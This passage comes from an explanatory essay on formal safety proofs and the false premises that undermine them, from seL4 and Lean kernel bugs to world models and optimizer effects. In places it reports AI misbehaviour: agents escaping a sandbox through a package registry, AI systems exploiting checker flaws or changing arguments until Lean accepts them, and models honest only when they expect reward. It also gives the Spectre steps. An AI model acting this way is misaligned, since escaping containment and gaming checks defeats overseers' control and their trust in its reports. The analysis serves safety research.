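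Kang and Kim show that consistency is enough for safety claims, without the stronger assumption that the theory proves only true statements. Suppose a theory proves that a program is safe, but the program violates the specification on some input after 500 steps. The record of those steps can be written out as a proof of the violation. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it is not, so it would be inconsistent.

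Many proofs can share a verifier, a theory and a set of definitions, so each proof benefits from earlier scrutiny of these shared parts. Mathematicians have studied the consistency of the usual theories for about a century, although verifiers have had errors. But engineers have to check whether the model matches reality again for each deployed system. In the July 2026 sandbox escape, the defenders had treated a package registry only as a way to download software, but it could also send requests to other servers. According to Kang and Kim, a safety proof for the defenders' model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

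This fit is harder to establish for systems that build their world model while running. A self-driving car, for example, uses machine learning to locate other road users from camera images. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that engineers can build a highly reliable guard to check each planned manoeuvre, but that the guard relies on this learned model of the road. Similarly, if the household robot's sensor misses a child, the verifier can approve a move that endangers the child even though its arithmetic is correct.

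Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guards with simpler models, such as automatic emergency braking that uses radar and only has to prevent forward collisions on highways at speeds below 80 miles per hour. Engineers can justify such a model much more easily. But the protection is crude, because the brakes may engage unnecessarily and even cause a rear-end collision.

### Why undecidability does not rule out a proof

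Kang and Kim use computability theory to prove that no program can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Their proof is a reduction from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. It starts with a program Q that is known to be unsafe. For any program e, they construct a new program that first simulates e, which does no harm, and then behaves like Q if e stops. The new program is therefore unsafe exactly if e stops. A universal safety checker could then determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

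The result concerns a single procedure for all programs, so it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that starts at 0 and adds 2 forever will never reach 7, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and 7 is odd. If reaching 7 would be a violation, this proves the program safe for all time, even though nobody can run it to the end.

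Such a proof uses an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out a violation. In the safety proof for LoSBO, the invariant is that every input in the safe set is safe, and in the Lyapunov method, it is that v stays at or below c.

The verifier in Guaranteed Safe AI only has to recognize valid proofs and reject everything else, so the approach does not need a universal checker. The verifier will reject some safe systems, since some have no proof in the chosen theory and others have proofs that nobody finds. Kang and Kim therefore advise engineers to design a system so that its safety can be proved, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

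Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a fixed system can be verified at a given moment. But if the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will still be safe after the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can keep a safety certificate automatically.

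This result also concerns all systems at once. A particular system could require a fixed verifier to accept a safety proof for each new version before installing it. Each version would then have its own certificate, but the system would have to give up any useful change for which it found no proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the containment strategies that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness.

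### The dispute over world models

The main dispute is whether anyone can build a world model that fits reality well enough. Ammann (2025) answers the most common objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann co-authored the Guaranteed Safe AI paper and now directs the programme on the subject at ARIA, a British research agency.

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, argues that any guarantees will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model but replies that the model only has to be a *sound over-approximation*, not exact, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, if a temperature will always stay below 50, a model that allows every value below 50 is sound, even though it doesn't predict the temperature. The household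 robot's model works this way, because it allows many paths that no person would ever take.

This reply removes the need for precision, but engineers still have to know that the temperature stays below 50. That claim covers all circumstances, as does the claim that the pendulum's clearance never changes by more than 3 cm per unit.

Dickson also objects that a prover would need detailed data about the initial state of the relevant part of the world. Ammann answers that only exact predictions require such data, and that a bound is often enough. The robot example supports this, since its verifier needs one distance and no information about the person's intentions. The argument is weaker for systems without such a simple bound.

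Dickson also cites the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain errors, but nobody proved that the lander would reach the surface safely. Ammann replies that engineers often need to model only one level of a physical system. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it later beat some human players. But as Ammann acknowledges, this simplification has no certified error bound. The robot shows that a simple model can work well in practice, as SafeOpt does with β = 2.

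The two sides disagree most concretely about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and supports formal verification in general, but says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that meeting that requirement would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

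Ammann defends a narrower check to establish that a virus cannot infect people. It would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and determine whether any pair could let the virus in. The check assumes that the virus has no other way into a cell. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider screening system built on it is beyond current capabilities.

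Omohundro gives a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make anything else. This is far more feasible, but also a weaker claim than the 2023 paper's. The proof no longer involves biology, and the premise that the listed sequences are harmless rests on the board's judgement.

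Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model leaves the safety problem unsolved, having "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model is accurate and the verification sound, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time analysing specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Ammann adds that outsiders can then inspect and challenge them.

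Both points are right, and which matters more depends on the task. Moving the problem into a new premise helps if that premise is easier to check than the original claim. For example, finding out how fast people walk indoors is easier than predicting everything a robot's planner might do. For a chatbot, a premise about how all readers will react is no easier to check than the claim that its advice is harmless.

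Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate along only one successful path, while a safety proof needs one that covers every path. People may also be unable to understand the AI's own model.

The critics' view of which tasks suit the approach has largely prevailed. Ammann writes that it suits fields with a solid scientific basis and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is not a promising way to build safe chatbots and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann also agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are too complex to verify, but replies that the approach does not require verifying them because the verifier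 checks the system's outputs.

A commenter on the post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when explaining why the work matters. Ammann answers in the post that narrow applications can still reduce those dangers, for example by securing water supplies and power grids against attack.

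Another commenter asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Ammann's post proposes limiting how much an AI system can communicate. If a verifier proves that a problem has exactly one acceptable solution, the system can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A third commenter suggests adding the premise that people are safe from manipulation by fewer than N bits, but admits that nobody knows a good value for N. Twenty such answers can encode about a million messages. The added premise reduces human behaviour to a single number, but engineers have no better way to determine N than they have to determine B.

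### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to put these ideas into practice. It originally planned to demonstrate AI systems whose outputs reach the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple expected many of the required abilities to arrive without a team developing specialized AI for the programme, so ARIA stopped selecting one.

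The agency instead decided to expand its toolkit for mathematical modelling and verification. The toolkit had focused on controlling physical systems and would now also cover software, hardware and networks of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million intended for specialized AI to the toolkit. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims mainly to make society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. The premises are easier to defend there because a program follows written rules much more closely than a patient or a voter does. But a proof about software still depends on the hardware and on a description of what attackers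 can do.

According to the thesis, AI agents will write and check proofs on a scale that people cannot follow. As this happens, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. One part of the programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. Another covers how the recipient of a proof can be sure that it describes the system in front of them.

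As proofs become easier to produce, the main remaining difficulty is thus establishing the premises. A tool that produces counterexamples can refute a false premise, as a surprising reading can refute L = 3, but it cannot confirm a true one. For scientific models of the climate or the economy, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent climate model contains no contradictions, but its forecasts may still be wrong.

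## How have the premises of other rigorous proofs failed?

False premises have undermined proofs about operating systems, distributed databases, algorithms and encryption, even though the reasoning in those proofs was correct. In 2026, a widely used proof checker also turned out to accept invalid proofs. How useful a proof remained depended on which premise had failed and whether anyone had written it down.

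### A verified operating system kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which program may use which part of memory. A bug in it could let one program read or overwrite the data of all the others. Its developers therefore proved, with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. Further proofs establish integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission, and confidentiality, meaning that secrets do not leak from one program to another.

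seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the premises. On ARM processors, the proofs take about 340 lines of assembly code for granted, and they leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that no other device writes directly to memory in a way that harms the kernel. Many network cards do write directly to memory because it is faster. Anyone who connects such a card has to verify its driver too, since a faulty driver could make the card overwrite the kernel.

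Even the machine-checked part depends on some human judgement. The kernel controls the mechanism through which it accesses its own memory, so the developers had to work out the conditions under which this is harmless. The proof checker confirms that the kernel meets these conditions, but not that the list of conditions is complete.

The developers know that one of their premises is false. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, but the model does not cover timing. In January 2018, several research teams disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that use such a channel. To save time, modern processors execute instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, and discard the results if it does not. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. In simplified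 form, an attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gets the processor to run ahead of a permission check and read a secret byte, for example the value 83.
2. Still running ahead, the processor uses this value to fetch entry 83 of a table with 256 entries. The entry is now in the cache.
3. The permission check fails, and the processor discards both results, but entry 83 stays in the cache.
4. The attacker measures how long each of the 256 entries takes to load. Only entry 83 loads quickly, so the secret byte is 83.

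The program never receives the secret as the result of an instruction, so a model that describes results but not timing contains no leak. A confidentiality proof based on that model is valid but does not rule out the attack.

The other proofs kept their value because they don't use the premise about leaks. As the seL4 project notes, they imply that the kernel is free of whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows and null pointer dereferences. Because the premises were listed, users could see that the attacks affected confidentiality and not integrity, without re-examining thousands of lines of C code.

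Such a list can also become shorter. Users of seL4 once had to trust the compiler, the program that translates C code into machine code. On supported processors, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output. The seL4 developers think the premises about assembly and start-up code could be eliminated the same way, but that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. For example, no proof about the code can prevent a cosmic ray from changing a value in memory.

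### Bugs at the edges of verified code

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even if messages get lost, and the protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. The developers of all three prototypes had written machine-checked proofs that their implementations were correct.

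The researchers looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none in more than eight months. They found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

Several bugs came from a wrong model of the network. Chapar's algorithms assume that every message arrives exactly once, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a user stored the text "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second user read the request and stored "Reply" under another name. A duplicate of the first message then reached a third server and restored "NA", so a user there saw the reply but not the request. Chapar's proof rules out this kind of inconsistency if the network does not duplicate messages.

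Other bugs came from wrong limits. A Verdi server that had been offline while the others processed about 200 requests needed a single large message to catch up. Its buffer for incoming messages was too small, and it crashed. The developers enlarged the buffer, which is like raising B after finding that it was too low. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the server that tried to help it crashed because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory. The proof of that function was correct but did not cover memory use.

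IronFleet's servers recognized repeated requests and carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Without that check, a request to add 10 to a counter would add 20 if it arrived twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the recognition of repeats, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and had not set out to prove this property. Both views of what the proof should cover may be reasonable, but a user who expected it to cover repeated requests would have been mistaken.

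Chapar also checked a sample program for sharing photos. The check should have confirmed that a photo was available whenever a user could see the post announcing it. By mistake, it only retested whether the post was visible, so it could never fail.

The proofs were still very useful. Mature distributed systems without proofs have many known protocol bugs, but eight months of searching found none in these three systems. The failures were also concentrated in the interface code, which was usually only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing this code, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But their sample is small, and they mostly studied source code and specifications, so they may have missed failures in the operating system or the hardware.

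In safe exploration, the sensor is part of such an interface. LoSBO's proof is correct for any sensor whose error never exceeds E, but a loose cable can cause a larger error without any change to the algorithm.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

For a long time, verification was too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that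 no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure.

A fuzz test can try only a tiny share of these inputs. A 64 MB input has about 500 million bits, so there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possibilities. The proofs cover all of them and run to about 180 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

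EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these guarantees apply only to 239 ways of calling the libraries, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They guarantee that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Users can check several of these limits against their own situation. A company that processes 100 MB files knows that the guarantee does not apply. If it uses ARM processors, the compiler produces different machine code, which the proofs do not cover either. An application may also call a library in an order that none of the 239 tests uses. Even within the limits, a program can exit normally and return a wrong answer. Preventing that requires proving a stronger specification, as Claude also did when it showed that the Linux kernel's version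 of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

These premises are easier to check than the ones that failed in Chapar and Verdi, because a user can look up a file size or a processor type. Establishing that the RISC-V model matches a real chip is much harder, and the timing attacks of 2018 are a reason to be cautious about that premise.

People also have far less to review than the length of the proofs suggests. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the reference software of the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that users have to trust. That is still a lot for people to check carefully.

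### Errors in a proof checker

The Signal proofs are written for Lean, a proof assistant in which a relatively small program, the *kernel*, checks every proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, and the kernel accepted it only because of a bug in its code, as Lean's chief architect explains in an August report, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

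The bug involved definitions of data types that contain other data types. In some cases, the kernel dropped part of a definition before checking it, so it missed any error in that part. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan used the bug to write a short proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof. Since every statement follows from False, a kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to certify anything, including that a dangerous program is safe. The developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

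Checking the disproof with a second program did not necessarily help. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug, though the current version would have rejected it. The disproof relied on both bugs, using an expression that the kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda accepted as valid. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a report about the nanoda bug.

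More errors followed. According to Lean's release notes, which Kang and Kim cite, version 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack the kernel. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to construct two different proofs of False.

A bug in the kernel does not make earlier theorems false. Exploiting the July bug required a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal input process catches the error. Anyone can also quickly recheck old proofs with a corrected kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one new kernel checks Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. A flaw in a checker is therefore easier to repair than a wrong value of B. Engineers can recompute the safe set with a better value, but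 they can't undo a crash that the wrong one caused.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has come with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that it never accepts a proof of False, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche. But the official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so the guarantee still relies partly on that kernel. Errors in Lean's compiler could also affect con-leche, so the developers added a Rust translation, which uses a different compiler.

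A checker can also work perfectly but confirm a different theorem from the one readers have in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such code, recommends certain tests before anyone relies on it, and notes that nobody has done them systematically for these papers. In a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases, or about one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees only that "the code passed Lean"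 could still wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem.

A written proof can also differ from its formal version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and concludes that the two do not correspond. An AI system that must produce code Lean accepts may change the argument until it passes. The formal theorem is then proved, but the steps in the written text are not confirmed. The same can happen when an AI system translates a safety specification from ordinary language, so people would have to compare the formal version with what they meant.

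### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some proofs rest on mathematical conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better algorithms exist, but Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured in 1999 that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves every case in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible δ approaches 1 as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows.

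Researchers used these conjectures to show that other problems are hard. One example is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Spelling checkers and genetic analysis use it. The standard method takes about N² steps for two texts of length N. In 2015, Backurs and Indyk proved that an algorithm that takes N^1.99 steps would contradict SETH.

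Their proof turns a formula into two texts. It splits the n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) combinations of values. Each text encodes all combinations of one half, so its length N is roughly 2^(n/2), and the distance between the texts reveals whether the formula can be true. An algorithm with N^1.99 steps would therefore decide the formula in about

(2^(n/2))^1.99 = 2^(0.995n)

steps, however many variables each condition involves. SETH rules this out because the exponent would stay below n by a fixed percentage.

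In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so nobody has to rely on Lean alone. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than δn for every positive δ. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is also false, because it implies ETH.

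The theorem of Backurs and Indyk is still correct, and their translation into texts still works. But since SETH is false, the theorem no longer gives a reason to think that edit distance is hard. It doesn't show that edit distance is easy either, because the conclusion of a conditional can be true even when its premise is false, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT does not compare texts.

Some results have other support. In 2016, Abboud and colleagues derived a similar conclusion about edit distance from a weaker assumption about a much more general class of logical problems, which a fast algorithm for 3-SAT does not directly solve. Results that assume only that P differs from NP are also unaffected, because that question remains open. Deriving a result from the weakest sufficient premise offers some protection, even if a stronger premise seems safe at the time.

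As with a Lipschitz constant, evidence could refute the hypothesis but not confirm it. Researchers failed for 27 years to find a fast algorithm, and then a single algorithm refuted the hypothesis. An algorithm that took 2^(0.01n) steps would have been compatible with the hypothesis for a smaller δ, but this one takes 2^o(n) steps, which rules out every positive δ.

### Cryptography

Security proofs in cryptography usually show that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem. Rabin's encryption method from 1979 is a simple example. The public key N is the product of two secret primes. The sender squares the message and sends the remainder after division by N. Reading the message requires finding a square root of this remainder.

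Rabin proved that anyone who can find such square roots can also factor N. Take N = 77, and suppose we pick the number 10 at random. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Suppose that an attacker's program, given 23, returns 45 as a square root. This is correct, because 45² = 2,025 = 26 × 77 + 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes. The program receives only the remainder, so its answer cannot depend on which root we picked. Each attempt therefore has at least even odds of revealing a factor, and a few attempts are usually enough.

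The premise is that factoring N is hard when N has hundreds of digits, which nobody has proved. People believe it because decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed, the same kind of evidence that supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

A false premise would do more damage here than for edit distance. Someone who knows the factors of N can easily compute square roots, so a fast factoring method would break Rabin's encryption as well as remove the reason to trust it. It would also expose messages that attackers had recorded years earlier, because replacing the encryption would protect only future messages.

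On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They do not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use.

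Outsiders therefore cannot tell which premise failed, or by how much. A new attack might reduce the work needed to break a key from 2^128 steps to 2^100, and longer keys could then restore the margin. Or it might be so fast that no practical key length would help. The affected algorithms may also have no security proof of this kind, since the security of many widely used ciphers is an assumption based on years of unsuccessful attacks.

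According to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and mostly rely on different mathematical problems. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to these standards to the first half of 2027. Once the algorithms are public, security proofs will help identify which other systems depend on the same hard problem.

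Designers can also make a conclusion hold if either of two premises is true. Signal's handshake, the procedure by which two phones agree on a secret key, combines an older method with a post-quantum one, so an attacker who only listens has to break both to learn the key. Engineers tuning a pendulum could similarly try a new gain only if LoSBO's rule and a Gaussian process band both certify it. The trial is then safe if either LoSBO's premises hold or the band is valid at that gain, but the safe set is smaller.

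### Types of failure and their counterparts

The five types of failure differ most in how people can repair them. The cryptographic weaknesses are not in the table because their type is not yet public.

| Type of failure | Example | What remained valid or useful | Counterpart in safe exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | Verdi's buffer was too small for the messages a server needed after 200 missed requests | The protocol proof; a larger buffer fixed the problem | B or L is too low; a higher value restores the guarantee but allows less exploration |
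| Model that does not fit the system | seL4's hardware model leaves out timing; Chapar's algorithms assume that messages arrive exactly once | seL4's proofs of correctness and integrity; Chapar's proof for reliable networks | The function is outside the kernel's family, or the machine changes during tuning; no value of B helps |
| Flawed checker | Lean's kernel accepted a proof of False | Proofs that a corrected kernel still accepts | The program computes the safe set incorrectly, or uses β = 2 where the theorem requires a larger value |
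| Refuted conjecture | A fast algorithm for 3-SAT disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The implications, and results with a weaker premise | Two readings differ by more than L allows; certificates based on that L lose their support, although the certified gains may be safe |
| Inadequate specification | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to ignore repeated requests | The properties that the specification did include | The arm keeps its distance from the obstacle, but the motor overheats because nobody included temperature in the safety measure |

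## Does a system that optimizes make a false premise more dangerous?

If a certificate's premises are true, every certified action is safe, so it doesn't matter how the system chooses among them. But if a premise is false, some certified actions may be dangerous. An optimizing system can take these far more often than one that chooses at random, because the same error that makes an action look safe may also make it look attractive.

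### The pull towards the edge in safe exploration

SafeOpt and LoSBO try the certified maximizer or expander with the widest uncertainty interval, rather than a random certified input. The widest intervals tend to be far from earlier measurements, where the certificate extrapolates the most and an error in L or B does the most damage.

In the LoSBO example, a reading of 1.0 and an assumed L of 2 certified every input within 0.45 of the one tried. Suppose the sensor read 0.1 too high, so the true value there is 0.9, and the function actually falls by 2.2 per unit in both directions. The function then drops below the threshold of 0 at a distance of 0.9/2.2 = 0.41, and a random choice from the certified range would be unsafe about 9 per cent of the time. But LoSBO tries the outer edge of the range next, because the Gaussian process is most uncertain there and the edge counts as an expander if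 its upper bound is well above the threshold. The true value at the edge is 0.9 − 2.2 × 0.45 = −0.09, which is below the threshold.

The search for a maximum can also lead away from danger. In the original SafeOpt, the best inputs are also the safest. This no longer holds when engineers separate performance from safety, because the fastest or most accurate settings may lie close to the safety limit.

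It is less clear how much the selection rule matters in practice. The violation rates that Fiedler and colleagues measured include its effect, but isolating that effect would require a comparison with an algorithm that picks certified inputs at random.

### One thousand certified actions

Suppose a verifier certifies 1,000 actions, and 10 of them are dangerous because a premise is false. A system that picks at random takes a dangerous action 1 per cent of the time.

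Now suppose the system scores every action for performance and takes the one with the highest score. The scores of the 990 safe actions are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the 10 dangerous actions have the same spread but are centred on 3. The best safe action typically scores about 3.2 and the best dangerous one about 4.5. If M is the highest score among the safe actions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, then

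P(the system takes a safe action) = E[Φ(M − 3)¹⁰] ≈ 0.025.

The system therefore takes a dangerous action about 97 per cent of the time. If the dangerous actions look better by two standard deviations, the figure is about 67 per cent, and for one standard deviation it is about 15 per cent. With no advantage, it is 1 per cent, and if the dangerous actions look worse, optimization makes the system less likely to choose them. Searching fewer actions also lowers the figure. A system that draws ten actions at random and takes the best chooses a dangerous one only about 9 per cent of the time, even when the advantage is three standard deviations.

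A system that chooses at random will probably take a dangerous action eventually too. After 300 choices, the chance that it has taken at least one is 95 per cent. Optimization makes the accident happen sooner, which leaves less time to notice that a premise is false.

Dangerous actions may score better on a system's objective, as the household robot shows. Its certificate assumed that people move at 2 m/s or less, and it approved a move only if the nearest person was at least 2 m away. If someone in the house runs at 2.5 m/s, the robot needs a distance of 0.5 + (1 + 2.5) × 0.5 = 2.25 m, so the certificate wrongly approves moves that start between 2 and 2.25 m from a person. A planner that minimizes delivery time will often choose these moves, because keeping a greater distance means waiting or taking a detour.

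### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to overestimation even if no option has a systematic advantage. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is correct on average, with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment for whoever chooses that option. With 1,000 such options, the expected disappointment would be about 3.2.

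The chosen option in this example is no worse than the other two, but its estimate is too high, which becomes a safety problem when a certificate relies on it. Suppose ten gains all have a true clearance of 1.9 cm, just below the limit of 2 cm. The sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, and the engineers accept any gain with a reading of at least 2 cm. Each gain has a 16 per cent chance of passing. If the system measures all ten and submits the one with the highest reading, the chance that an unsafe gain passes rises to 82 per cent. An AI system that generates proofs until a flawed checker accepts one also benefits from repeated attempts, and AI systems have already found several flaws in Lean's kernel.

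Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing. If the true values vary around 0 as much as the errors do, each estimate should be halved, so an estimate of 2 becomes 1. After this correction, the winner is no longer expected to fall short of its estimate. But the correction depends on knowing how much the true values vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, each estimate should be multiplied by 0.2 instead of 0.5. The correction thus needs its own premise, as do the methods that replace B with a distribution over functions.

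### Rounding errors in verified neural networks

Researchers have measured the difference between ordinary and deliberately chosen cases for image classifiers. A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. A robustness certificate states that no image within a given distance of the original changes the classifier's answer. Most of these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216.

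Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a verifier certified by only a tiny margin. They tested 64 such images with five ways of running the networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a nearby image that the running network classified differently, although the certificate ruled this out. A second, more conservative verifier proved 29 of 32 ordinary images of digits robust but none of the specially chosen images. But it also gave false certificates when Jia and Rinard could design the network as well.

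Later work confirmed that other verifiers had the same problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the hardware and software that run them. Every verifier they tested missed the harmful behaviour of at least one such network.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied certificates that resemble LoSBO's. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between the highest score and each of the others, and certifies an image if every gap is larger than L times the permitted distance. With a gap of 2.0, L = 5 and a distance of 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5, so rounding errors of a millionth make no difference in this case.

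Murray searched for false certificates among the test images at the usual distances for three networks with ordinary training and found none. Murray then changed the networks' weights to make rounding errors larger. In one network, the errors grew about a million times larger, while accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier's calculation was essentially unchanged. After the change, the search refuted 24 certificates for the first network (0.25 per cent of those issued), 204 for the second (2.5 per cent) and 370 for the third (7.9 per cent). The real numbers may be higher, because the search does not find every false certificate.

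The premise that arithmetic is exact was false for all of these networks, but it did no harm in practice until someone chose the weights to exploit it. Ordinary networks therefore provide little evidence about a network that an adversary has designed, or one in which optimization happens to have made rounding errors large.

### Training that rewards a grader's approval

Training is a form of optimization, and it can undermine premises about how an AI system behaves. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that is honest only when it expects a reward passes the same honesty tests as one that is honest anyway, just as two functions that differ only in an unmeasured dip produce the same readings. Good results on these tests therefore don't establish that a model is honest, though developers may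 want to argue that they do.

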